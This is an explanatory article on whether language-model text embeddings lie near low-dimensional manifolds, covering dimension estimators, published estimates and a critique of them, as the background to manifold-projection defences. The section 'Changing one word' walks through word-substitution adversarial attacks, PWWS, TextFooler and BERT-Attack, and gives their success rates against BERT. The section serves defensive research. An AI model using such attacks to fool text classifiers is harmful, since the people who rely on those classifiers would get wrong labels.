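# Do text embeddings lie near a low-dimensional manifold, and can that protect language models from adversarial text?

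## What does it mean for text to lie near a low-dimensional manifold?

Before a language model can classify a film review or continue a sentence, it converts the text into vectors called embeddings, which are lists of several hundred or several thousand numbers. An embedding with 768 numbers marks a point in a 768-dimensional space. According to the manifold hypothesis, the points for ordinary text occupy very little of that space and gather near a manifold, a thin set along which they vary in only a few independent directions. Researchers relied on this hypothesis for images and speech long before today's language models. They also use it to defend models against adversarial text, because wording chosen to fool a model may push the embedding off the manifold, where a defender could detect or undo the change.

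### From words to vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes step by step. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In the book's example, the words "Thanks for all the" become 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The model then looks up the rows with those numbers in a large table called the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector, and in the simplest scheme the model adds a second vector to it that encodes the token's position. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to every token's vector a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, giving more weight to the more relevant ones.

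Many of the experiments on this subject use BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Its base version has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, 768 numbers per vector and 12 layers, and it accepts up to 512 tokens of input (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*).

This machinery produces three different objects, which the literature on the geometry of text often fails to distinguish. A *token input embedding* is a row of the model's embedding table. The word "bank" has the same row whether the sentence is about rivers or loans, and BERT-base has 30,000 such rows regardless of the input text.

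A *contextual embedding* is the vector at a token's position after one or more layers have mixed in information from the surrounding tokens. Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and the same sentence ending in "wide". BERT attends to words on both sides, so "it" can get one vector in the first sentence, where it means the chicken, and another in the second, where it means the road. A model that reads only from left to right gives "it" the same vector in both, because the sentences are identical up to that word.

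A *text embedding* is a single vector for a whole text. BERT puts a special marker token, CLS, in front of every input, and a classifier multiplies the final-layer vector at that token by a matrix of learned weights and turns the result into probabilities for "positive" and "negative". Some systems average the final vectors of all tokens instead. In a left-to-right model, the last token's vector represents the text because it is the only one that can depend on every token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on that vector because it alone determines the model's prediction of the next token. A single vector is convenient, but according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), other tokens and earlier layers of BERT hold useful information that the CLS vector lacks.

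A result about one of these objects may fail for another, so a defence that corrects text embeddings needs evidence about text embeddings specifically. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) reject the hypothesis for the token input embeddings of four language models, and they caution that a sequence of individually embedded tokens differs from an embedding of the whole sequence. Measurements in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggest that results may not carry over, because two methods of estimating dimension disagree on the raw token vectors but agree from the first layer onwards.

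### A noisy circle

A circle in three-dimensional space has an *ambient dimension* of 3, because each of its points has three coordinates. Its *intrinsic dimension* is 1, because a point confined to the circle can only move forwards or backwards along it. The circle is a *manifold*, which is a set that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension around each of its points, though it may curve overall. A short enough arc is nearly a straight segment, just as a small patch of a sphere, which is a two-dimensional manifold, is nearly a flat disc. Mathematicians define dimension in several ways, but *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) explains that the common definitions all give the same number for a smooth manifold.

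A circle and a sphere some distance apart form a *union of manifolds*, and no single intrinsic dimension describes both pieces. We can report the dimension around each point, which is 1 on the circle and 2 on the sphere, or follow the convention that a union has the dimension of its highest-dimensional piece, which here is 2. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) discuss both options in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, and cite evidence that common image collections look more like a union than a single manifold, with images of different categories on separate pieces.

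Real data miss the manifold by a little. Suppose the data are a thousand points scattered around the circle, each displaced at random by about 0.05 in every coordinate. The *distance to the manifold* $M$ from a point $p$ is the distance to the closest point of $M$:

$$d(p, M) = \inf_{q \in M} |p - q|$$

For the unit circle, if $p = (x, y, z)$ and $\rho = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$, the distance is $\sqrt{(\rho - 1)^2 + z^2}$ and the closest point is $(x/\rho,\ y/\rho,\ 0)$. The data point (1.2, 0, 0.1) lies about 0.22 from the circle, and its closest point is (1, 0, 0). *Nearest-point projection* replaces a point with the closest point on the manifold. Here, it keeps the point's position along the circle and removes its displacement from the circle.

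Projection breaks down at the circle's centre, where every point of the circle is 1 away and no single point is closest. The *reach* of a manifold is the largest number $\tau$ such that every point closer than $\tau$ to the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. The unit circle has reach 1. Sharp bends reduce the reach, and so do places where the manifold nearly touches itself, as *Density estimation on an unknown submanifold* (2019) illustrates with a pair of curves. If a second circle passes within 0.1 of the first, the reach of their union is at most 0.05, because a point midway across the gap is equally close to both circles and a tiny shift there can move its projection from one to the other.

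Noise also makes dimension depend on scale. Within a window much smaller than 0.05, the points scattered around the circle spread in all three directions. Within a radius of 0.3, they form a slightly thick line. A radius of 2 takes in most or all of the circle, which a straight line cannot approximate. Wang and Marron (2008), in *A scale-based approach to finding effective dimensionality in manifold learning*, measured the effect of scale using 100 points along a segment of length 1, displaced vertically. They averaged an angle that is 0 when neighbouring points fall on a line and about 0.785 when they fill a plane. With displacements of about 0.03, the average was 0.599 in a small window and 0.112 in a large one, so the same data looked like a plane in the small window and nearly like a line in the large one. With displacements of 0.3, the average was above 0.7 in both windows, and the line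 could no longer be detected in either.

The intrinsic dimension of noisy data can therefore be measured only at scales larger than the noise but smaller than those at which the manifold curves noticeably. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) traces this condition to work by Little and colleagues. There must also be enough data points within that range of scales. *Manifold Diffusion Geometry* (2024) estimates that 50 points are enough to recognise a circle through considerable noise, while a sphere might need 50², or 2,500, for the same confidence. Each further dimension multiplies the number of points needed by 50.

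### The hypothesis, stated so that it can fail

The usual claim that "the data lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold" is, taken literally, true of any finite dataset. Binnie and colleagues point out that a one-dimensional curve can pass through every point of such a dataset if there is no limit on how much it twists. They conclude that intrinsic dimension can only be a property of the underlying source from which the data are sampled, not of the dataset itself. The claim is therefore informative only if it limits how much the manifold can twist.

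Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, supply the limits. They consider all manifolds of dimension $d$ with volume at most $V$ and reach at least $\tau$ (for a curve, "volume" means length). The bound on volume excludes a curve that winds through the whole space, and the bound on reach excludes sharp corners and near-collisions. If $P$ is the probability distribution that generates the data, the hypothesis is that some manifold $M$ in this family satisfies

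$$\int d(x, M)^2 \, dP(x) \le \varepsilon$$

In words, the mean squared distance from a random data point to $M$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

They also prove that an algorithm can test this from a finite sample, up to constant factors in $V$, $\tau$ and $\varepsilon$. The hypothesis is attractive because the number of points the algorithm needs does not grow with the ambient dimension, so it needs no more points in 768 dimensions than in 3. The number does grow steeply with the intrinsic dimension $d$, through a term $V/\tau^d$. Halving the reach $\tau$ multiplies that term by $2^d$, which is 2 for a curve and about a million for a 20-dimensional manifold. In practice, researchers who study language models rarely attempt such a test and estimate the dimension instead.

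To apply the definition to text, we have to choose a model, a layer, a kind of embedding and a population of texts, such as English film reviews. Let $F$ be the function that maps a review $x$ to its $n$-dimensional text embedding $t = F(x)$. The hypothesis is that, for random reviews, $t$ typically lies within a distance $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of a manifold, or a union of manifolds, whose dimension is far below $n$ and whose reach is at least $\tau$. For projection to be useful, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ should also be well below $\tau$, because otherwise the embeddings of ordinary reviews will often have no clear nearest point on the manifold.

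Scale matters for text embeddings, as it does for the circle. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, cut off Wikipedia passages right after a chosen noun, so that the last token's vector was both the noun's contextual embedding and a summary of the passage. One collection had 400 passages for each of 25 nouns. Vectors of the same noun form a cloud, and in most layers a point's 16 nearest neighbours are nearly all other uses of the same noun. Of its 512 nearest neighbours, at least 113 must belong to other nouns, because only 399 other uses of the same noun exist. The 16 neighbours therefore show how context changes one noun's vector, while the 512 show how the different nouns lie relative to each other. Either structure could be called the manifold of the data, so a claim about the manifold's dimension means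 little without the scale.

### Why text is a harder case than images

The hypothesis has a physical motivation in the case of images. Fefferman and colleagues give the example of a three-dimensional object seen under varying light and camera angle. Moving the lamp slightly changes every pixel slightly, so the positions of the lamp and camera act as coordinates on a smooth surface within the space of all possible images.

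Sentences have no such paths between them. A writer can replace "dull" with "tedious", but no word lies three-tenths of the way between them, and the set of all sentences has no directions in which to move. Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, therefore assume that the embeddings $F(x)$, rather than the sentences themselves, lie near a low-dimensional manifold. They assume this manifold is a union of separate pieces because earlier studies found clusters among contextual embeddings.

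Text is still discrete after it is embedded. BERT-base accepts at most 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, so the numbers of possible inputs and embeddings are huge but finite. For left-to-right transformers, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different inputs almost surely get different last-token vectors, which makes each text its own isolated point. Schulte and Rügamer observe that a finite set of points has dimension zero. The manifold therefore has to be an idealisation, a smooth surface that describes the points well at scales coarser than the gaps between them. Projecting onto it will usually produce a vector that belongs to no text. A classifier can still label that vector, because its final step takes only a vector as input.

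### Changing one word

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a model err while keeping the same meaning to a human. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, but can change text only in discrete steps. The most common attack on text is a *word-substitution attack*, which searches for replacement words that change the classifier's answer but preserve the text's meaning.

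Suppose a classifier rates this invented review positive with probability 0.93: "The plot is thin, but the two leads are charming and the last scene is moving." The attacker deletes each word in turn and finds that "moving" affects the score most. The attacker then tries synonyms for it. "Touching" lowers the probability to 0.88 and "stirring" to 0.81, but "affecting" lowers it to 0.44, so the classifier now calls the review negative, though no human reader would. If "affecting" had not changed the label, the attacker would have kept the best swap and gone on to the next most important word.

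Published attacks follow this pattern and differ mainly in where the candidates come from. In the experiments of Nguyen and Luu, PWWS uses synonyms, TextFooler uses neighbours in a space of word vectors that places synonyms close together, and BERT-Attack uses BERT itself to predict which words would fit the gap. On IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews, the attacker could change at most 10% of the words and try at most 50 candidates for each. A separate embedding model had to score the altered review at 0.84 or more for similarity to the original, though this score only estimates whether the meaning survives. Despite these limits, BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell from about 92% on unaltered reviews to 6.5% under PWWS, 2.3% under TextFooler and 1.0% under BERT-Attack. Length helps the attacker. The reviews average 314 words, according to VinAI's summary of the same work, *Textual Manifold-based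 Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022), so the 10% limit allows about 31 substitutions, compared with one in the invented review.

If the altered review's embedding lies away from the manifold of natural reviews, a defender can detect it by its distance or project it back onto the manifold before classification, which is the principle of Nguyen and Luu's defence, TMD. Projection does not move an embedding that is already on the manifold, so the classifier still gives the wrong answer.

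## How is the dimension of a set of embeddings estimated, and what values are found?

Projection onto the manifold can undo more of an adversarial displacement when the manifold has fewer dimensions. If the embeddings of film reviews varied locally in 700 of their 768 dimensions, almost any displacement would run mostly along the manifold, and projection would barely change it. If they varied in only 20, most directions would lead away from the manifold. Researchers estimate the manifold's dimension from the distances between many embeddings.

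### Two distances per vector

TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours") is the simplest of the common estimators. For each vector, it computes the ratio $m = r_2/r_1$, where $r_1$ is the distance to the nearest other vector and $r_2$ is the distance to the second nearest.

Suppose the vectors lie on a $d$-dimensional manifold, and that around any one of them the density is roughly constant out to the second neighbour. Draw a ball around the vector that just reaches the second neighbour. Exactly one other point lies inside, the nearest neighbour, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The ratio $m$ exceeds a number $x$ when this point falls within a smaller ball of radius $r_2/x$. Dividing the radius of a $d$-dimensional ball by $x$ divides its volume by $x^d$, so

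$$P(m > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad x \ge 1$$

The distribution of ratios is the same in crowded and sparse regions, provided that the density changes little within each small ball.

It follows that $\log m$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most probable, is the number of vectors $N$ divided by the sum of their log ratios:

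$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log m_i}$$

If the mean log ratio is 0.05, the estimated dimension is 20. Half of the ratios should then be below $2^{1/20}$, or about 1.035, so a typical vector whose nearest neighbour is 10 units away has its second neighbour at about 10.35. The median ratio would be 2 on a curve, about 1.41 on a flat sheet, and 1.017 in 40 dimensions. Telling 20 dimensions from 40 therefore depends on differences of under 2% in distance.

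Random error is still small. If the ratios were independent, the relative standard error would be about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or about half a dimension for 1,800 vectors at $d = 20$. Noise is a bigger problem, because the two nearest neighbours reflect the smallest scale in the data, where noise hid the circle. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, note that noise typically makes TwoNN's estimate too high. The usual remedy is to repeat the estimate with fewer vectors, such as half or a quarter of them, so that neighbours are farther apart, and to look for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stops changing. Valeriani and colleagues reported estimates from a quarter of their data. They also tested the assumption of constant density on their protein and image data, and found that it held on average out to the sixth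 neighbour.

### Wider neighbourhoods

The same argument works with more than two neighbours. If the ball reaches the $k$-th neighbour, the $k-1$ nearer ones lie scattered evenly inside it, and the average of their log ratios again estimates $1/d$. This gives the maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel, one of many that Binnie and colleagues survey. For a single point it is

$$\hat d_k = \frac{k-1}{\log (r_k/r_1) + \log (r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log (r_k/r_{k-1})}$$

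where $r_j$ is the distance from the point to its $j$-th neighbour. Because it assigns a dimension to every point, it suits a union of manifolds whose pieces differ in dimension. A single local estimate is unreliable, though. Writing $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ above the fraction line removes the bias in large samples, and the variance is then $d^2/(k-3)$. With 20 neighbours and a true dimension of 20, the standard deviation is nearly 5.

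Researchers therefore combine the local estimates. A point whose neighbours happen to be almost equally far away gets a very large local estimate, which pulls up an ordinary average. It is better to average the log ratios over all points and then invert the result, which gives the harmonic mean of the local estimates. Binnie and colleagues describe the improvement at small $k$ as significant. At $k = 2$, this procedure is exactly the TwoNN formula above.

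Adding neighbours this way still leaves the nearest and noisiest ones in the sum. GRIDE, the "generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator", leaves them out. It uses the ratio $\mu = r_{2k}/r_k$ between the distances to the $2k$-th and the $k$-th neighbour. The ball that reaches the nearer of the two takes up a share $u = \mu^{-d}$ of the volume of the ball that reaches the farther one. Under the same assumption of constant density, this share has the probability density

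$$g(u) = \frac{[u(1-u)]^{k-1}}{B(k,k)}, \qquad 0 < u < 1$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a normalising constant here. A computer finds the $d$ that fits the observed ratios best. With $k = 1$ the formula reduces to TwoNN, and at every $k$ the median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, because a ball typically needs twice the volume to hold twice as many neighbours. In 20 dimensions that means going 3.5% farther out, whether from the first neighbour to the second or from the 32nd to the 64th.

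Repeating the calculation with $k = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on gives the dimension as a function of scale. A plateau in that curve is the best available sign that the scale is large enough to avoid noise and small enough to avoid the effects of curvature. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, picked the plateau by eye for each model and corpus, most often at $k = 32$. Halving or doubling $k$ changed their estimates very little. However, a larger $k$ requires the density to be roughly constant over a larger ball.

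### Linear dimension and curvature

An older approach ignores neighbours and asks how many straight directions the whole cloud of vectors occupies. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variation and the variance $\lambda_i$ along each. The analyst then counts directions until they account for, say, 90% of the total variance. Binnie and colleagues list several competing rules, such as counting every direction whose variance exceeds a set fraction of the largest, and warn that the answer can depend heavily on the cut-off. The participation ratio needs no cut-off:

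$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

It equals 10 if the variance is the same in ten directions and zero in the rest, and 1 if all the variance lies along one line.

For curved data these linear measures can be far higher than the intrinsic dimension. The circle already shows this, with a participation ratio of 2 and an intrinsic dimension of 1. An extreme case is the closed curve in 768 dimensions

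$$(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \dots,\ \cos 384t,\ \sin 384t)$$

for $t$ between 0 and $2\pi$. Its variance is ½ along each of the 768 axes and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so its participation ratio is 768, the highest possible. A point on it can still move only forwards or backwards, and TwoNN would return about 1 from a dense enough sample. A curved sheet behaves in the same way. Each small patch is nearly flat and two-dimensional, but patches in different places tilt in different directions, and PCA counts all the tilts together.

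The participation ratio can also underestimate the dimension. A flat ten-dimensional slab with a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along each of the other nine has a participation ratio of about 1.2, although a point in its interior can move in ten directions.

If the embeddings had a low linear dimension, a defender could project onto the flat space containing them with a single matrix multiplication, but if only their intrinsic dimension is low, the defender has to learn a curved surface from examples and project onto that.

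### Estimates from language models

Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, reported low-dimensional manifolds and isolated clusters in the contextual embeddings of language models. This was somewhat surprising because earlier studies of models such as BERT had emphasised that most of the vectors point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone.

Valeriani and colleagues measured how the dimension changes from layer to layer, mostly in models of proteins and images. They represented each of 25,299 protein sequences by the average of its token vectors. TwoNN's estimate rose in the first third of the layers to a peak of about 20 in the smallest of three models and 32 in the largest. It then dropped to between 5 and 7, and rose again towards the output. In a preliminary analysis of text, they found three peaks in the dimension of sentences from the Stanford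 Sentiment Treebank across the layers of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A sentence's neighbours shared its sentiment most often at the first dip after a peak.

In the first broad study of text, Cheng and colleagues measured the dimension of embeddings from five left-to-right models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. All have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The team drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three corpora (novels, Wikipedia articles and a mixture of web text, code and books). They kept the last token's vector at every layer and estimated the dimension by applying GRIDE to batches of 10,000 vectors.

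The estimates were on the order of 10 in every model, hundreds of times smaller than 4,096. In four of the models, a peak in the estimates began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second rise near the output was smaller than this peak in every model except OLMo. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models that Cheng and colleagues retested.

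Two comparisons suggest that the peak comes from something the models learned. It was absent in untrained models and grew over the course of Pythia's training. It also largely disappeared when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each corpus, which preserves how often each token appears but destroys grammar and meaning. In the middle layers, shuffled text had a lower dimension than ordinary text, so a low dimension does not indicate that text is natural. Cheng and colleagues interpret the high dimension in these layers as a sign of linguistic processing, because simple classifiers trained on the vectors begin to do well at grammatical and semantic tasks at about the same depth.

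Baroni, Cheng and colleagues replicated the peak with longer passages and a different estimator in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (January 2026). They split 50,000 100-word Wikipedia sequences into five sets of 10,000 and applied TwoNN to the last-token vectors of six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The estimated dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models, and three had another peak near the output. The estimates were again orders of magnitude smaller than the number of coordinates, which exceeds 3,500 in every model.

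Their main experiment used 50,000 pairs of artificial four-clause sentences. The first sentence in each pair followed the pattern "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting and ...", and the second replaced "and" with "that", which nests each clause inside the one before. From the middle layers onwards, the nested sentences had a clearly higher dimension in all the models. With only two clauses, the difference was slight or absent. Maximum dimension also mostly increased with length. It was highest for 100-word passages, lower for 18-word sentences, and lowest for sentences of 8 to 13 words. A figure for the dimension of English text in a model would therefore be incomplete without the length and type of the texts.

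*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (March 2026) reports exact numbers for ordinary prose. It tests six smaller left-to-right models on passages from the validation set of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It uses the vectors at every token position, about 1,800 per layer, instead of one vector per passage. The peaks below exclude the token input embeddings.

| Model | Coordinates per vector | TwoNN, peak | Maximum likelihood, peak | Maximum likelihood, final layer |
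|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The TwoNN peaks are nearly the same in the small and large models, although the large models have almost three times as many coordinates. The peak is therefore 2.5% to 2.8% of the available dimensions in the small models and 1.0% to 1.3% in the large ones. The maximum-likelihood estimates are 20% to 40% higher on the same vectors. That gap is many times larger than the random error for a sample this size, so the choice of estimator affects the result more than the choice of model. The 1,800 vectors also have less variety than 1,800 independent ones would, because many come from the same passages.

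Estimates for question answering fall in a similar range. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) gave 28 models multiple-choice questions and estimated the dimension of the last token's vectors with all three neighbour-based estimators. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, while the vectors had 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Each layer computes an update and adds it to a running total. The rise and fall in dimension across layers was clear in the updates but more gradual in the totals. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the dimension in the last layer.

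Estimates from different teams, methods and models are thus all in the tens or below. This agreement would be weaker evidence if the estimators shared a flaw, and Schulte and Rügamer argue that they do not track the true dimension at all. Nearly all of these figures come from left-to-right models processing encyclopaedia articles, books or exam questions, whereas TMD was built to protect classifiers of short texts such as film reviews. None of these studies reports the dimension of BERT's CLS vectors for film reviews.

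### One word's contexts or many words

An estimate in the tens could describe the contexts of a single word or the spread of different words. In their study of Wikipedia passages ending in nouns, Osman and colleagues worked out when it describes each. They assembled sets of 10,000 passages, with between one and 10,000 different final nouns per set, and measured the last-token vectors mainly in Qwen3-8B, where each has 4,096 coordinates.

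Suppose GRIDE compares the 64th and the 128th neighbour. In the set with 25 nouns and 400 passages for each, both neighbours are normally other uses of the same noun. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime. In the set with 1,000 nouns and only ten passages for each, both neighbours must belong to other nouns, which is the global regime. The switch begins when the number of passages per noun equals the rank of the farther neighbour, here at about 78 nouns. This prediction has no adjustable parameters, and it held at all six scales they tried and in seven other models.

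In the local regime, sets with fewer nouns have a higher dimension, perhaps because more uses of each noun show more of the ways context can alter it. In the global regime, the dimension instead rises with the number of nouns until the estimate levels off.

This can reverse a conclusion. In a straightforward comparison, nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer. But the 10,000 noun passages contained more than 2,600 different nouns, with fewer than four passages each, while the preposition passages shared about 43 words, with about 230 passages each. With neighbours counted up to the 128th, the noun estimate was therefore global and the preposition estimate mostly local. When Osman and colleagues restricted both classes to 25 words with 400 passages each, prepositions had the higher dimension.

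The same arithmetic applies to the earlier corpus studies, whose sequences end at arbitrary words. Among 10,000 such sequences, several hundred would end in a word as common as "the", while many rare words would end only one. TwoNN tends towards the local regime because it uses only two neighbours, and three sequences with the same last word are enough to supply them. Comparing the 32nd and 64th neighbours, as Cheng and colleagues usually did, requires 65 such sequences to stay in that regime. The middle-layer peak appears in both studies, which fits Osman and colleagues' finding that it exists in both regimes. Osman and colleagues also saw a sharp second peak in the late layers, but only in sets at the switch between regimes, and they consider it an artefact.

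### The token cloud of a single text

Some studies estimate the dimension of a single text, which is a different quantity from the dimension of a corpus. The points are the contextual embeddings of the text's tokens, so a review of 300 tokens gives a cloud of 300 points and one estimate. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2023) uses this estimate to recognise machine-written text. According to Osman and colleagues' summary of the result, machine-written text occupies a lower-dimensional subspace than human writing. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports that Ferrara and colleagues (2025) found a correlation between the dimension of token clouds in GPT-2 and how well the model predicts the next token.

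An estimate from the token vectors of one text measures how much those vectors vary from one position to the next. A corpus estimate takes one vector from each of thousands of texts and measures how the texts differ. Neither number determines the other. If the token vectors of every review formed the same ten-dimensional cloud, and reviews differed only in where the cloud's centre lay along a line from hostile to enthusiastic, each token cloud would have dimension 10, while the averaged text embeddings would have dimension 1. If instead each review's token vectors lay along a short segment and the centres spread out in 15 directions, the token clouds would have dimension 1 and the averaged embeddings would have dimension 15.

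A detector of machine-written text can score a text by the dimension of its token embeddings. A defence like TMD needs the dimension of embeddings from a whole corpus, because it corrects one vector per review and dimension cannot be estimated from a single vector. The token-position estimates in the table above fall between these two cases, since they pool the tokens of many passages.

### What an accurate low estimate would establish

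Suppose an estimated dimension of 20 is correct for the embeddings of film reviews in a 768-dimensional model. Around a typical review, the embeddings of similar reviews would then vary in about 20 independent directions, and the other 748 would contain little but noise. On average, only 20/768, or 2.6%, of the squared length of a random displacement would lie along the manifold. Projection would remove the rest, leaving a displacement about one-sixth as long. This is the best quantitative argument for projection defences, but it holds only for random displacements. An attacker who swaps words produces another readable review, so its embedding may well have moved along the 20 directions in which reviews normally vary.

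The estimate would be local, so 20 numbers might not work as coordinates for all reviews at once. A sphere, for example, is two-dimensional, but no two coordinates can vary continuously over the whole surface and identify every point uniquely. If the manifold were in separate pieces, each piece would need its own coordinates. The estimate also would not give the manifold's reach or the thickness of the noise around it, both of which affect projection.

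Twenty dimensions are few compared with 768, but still too many for the IMDB reviews to cover densely. Splitting each of 20 directions in half produces about a million cells, some twenty times the number of reviews, so most cells would contain none. A defender who learned the manifold from these reviews would have to infer its shape across large gaps by assuming that it bends smoothly. Knowing the dimension is also not enough to locate the manifold. The shuffled text of Cheng and colleagues had a low dimension too, so a defender has to learn which low-dimensional set belongs to natural reviews.

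## Do the estimates track the true dimension?

The estimates for language models are mostly in the tens or below, and they usually rise through the early layers and then fall. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension cannot rise in this way. If they are right, the estimates describe some other property of the embeddings, and a defender cannot assume that they measure the dimension of a manifold.

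### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

The argument starts from a property of the functions that make up a network. A function $f$ is *Lipschitz* if some constant $L$ limits how much it can stretch distances:

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,|x - y| \quad \text{for all } x, y$$

Matrix multiplication, softmax, the usual activation and normalisation functions, and the addition of a layer's update to its input are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. Standard attention is Lipschitz only on a bounded set of inputs, which is enough here. Hard routing, in which a model sends each token to a few chosen sub-networks, is not Lipschitz, because a tiny change of input can switch the choice. This matters little, since routing only splits the data into finitely many regions and the argument still holds within each.

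TwoNN, the maximum-likelihood estimator and GRIDE all aim at the *pointwise dimension*. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the share of the data within distance $r$ of a point $x$. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is

$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

On a smooth $d$-dimensional manifold, the share shrinks in proportion to $r^d$ and the limit is $d$.

Schulte and Rügamer prove that a Lipschitz function cannot raise this number. Suppose a layer sends $x$ to $y = f(x)$, and write $\nu$ for the distribution of its outputs. Every point within $r$ of $x$ ends up within $Lr$ of $y$, so

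$$\nu(B(y, Lr)) \ge \mu(B(x, r))$$

If the share around $x$ shrinks like $r^d$, the share around $y$ can't shrink any faster, because the constant $L$ changes the size of the ball but not the exponent. So a layer can stretch, fold or flatten a curve, but can't turn it into a surface.

The same holds for the Hausdorff dimension, which depends on how many small pieces it takes to cover a set. A Lipschitz layer turns any cover of a set into a cover of its image with the same number of pieces, each at most $L$ times as wide.

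Assuming that the data lie on a union of manifolds doesn't explain the rise either, because the lemma applies to each manifold separately, so the dimension of the highest-dimensional one cannot rise. Schulte and Rügamer also checked whether mixing several categories of images might cause the rise. They estimated the dimension separately for each of seven ImageNet categories in the image classifier ResNet-34, and the estimates still rose.

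Researchers often admit that their estimates are too low but compare layers anyway, assuming the error is similar in every layer. But by the lemma, the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next, so if the estimate rises from 10 to 20, the error must have changed by at least 10. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension. This is somewhat stronger than what they prove, because the lemma rules out the rises but is compatible with the falls in later layers.

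The argument also has a gap when it is extended from image networks to language models. The lemma requires each layer's output to be a function of the previous layer's output. This is true of all the token vectors in a text together, but not of the last token's vector alone, because attention brings in information from the other tokens. For example, BERT's CLS token has the same input vector for every film review, so the reviews start as a single point and become many different points after one layer. The dimension of one token's vectors could therefore rise even in an idealised model with continuous inputs, so the case against the estimates for text has to rest on a different result.

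### Why the limit is zero for text

In that result, Schulte and Rügamer extend the observation that text embeddings are isolated points to texts of any finite length. A finite vocabulary allows infinitely many such texts, but we can list them all, first those of one token, then those of two, and so on. Any model produces at most one vector for each text and position, so the vectors also form a countable set, and every countable set has Hausdorff dimension zero.

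The pointwise dimension is also zero. If a text has probability $c > 0$, the ball of radius $r$ around its vector contains at least a share $c$ of the data, however small $r$ is. As $r$ shrinks to zero, $\log c$ stays fixed while $\log r$ goes to minus infinity, so their ratio goes to zero.

The number of possible digital images is also finite, since each pixel takes one of a limited set of values. Schulte and Rügamer regard this as a technical detail of storage, because light varies continuously, whereas words are discrete to begin with.

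In the limit $r \to 0$, all text has dimension zero in every layer of every language model, so every positive estimate is wrong under that definition. But the definition is useless for comparing models, and researchers who measure a dimension of 20 are not denying that sentences are discrete. The result is better read as a reason to drop the limit and specify a scale.

### What makes the estimates rise

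The rise is too consistent across independently trained models to be an accident. To find its source, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 WikiText prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and took the last token's vector at every layer. They applied GRIDE at six scales, from the first and second nearest neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th.

They found that the vectors move apart from layer to layer. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1, and the estimators return a high dimension when the ratios are close to 1. If a typical vector's two nearest neighbours are 10 and 10.7 units away, the ratio is 1.07, which corresponds to about 10 dimensions. If both distances then grow by 10 units, the ratio falls to 1.035 and the estimate doubles to 20. In later layers, the farther neighbours move away slightly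 faster, and the estimates fall a little.

Vector length could explain this, because the vectors get longer and their average length follows nearly the same curve as the neighbour distances. The number of coordinates cannot be the cause, because it is 4,096 in every layer of all three models. The angles between vectors are also an unlikely cause, as average cosine similarity between prompts stays near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia.

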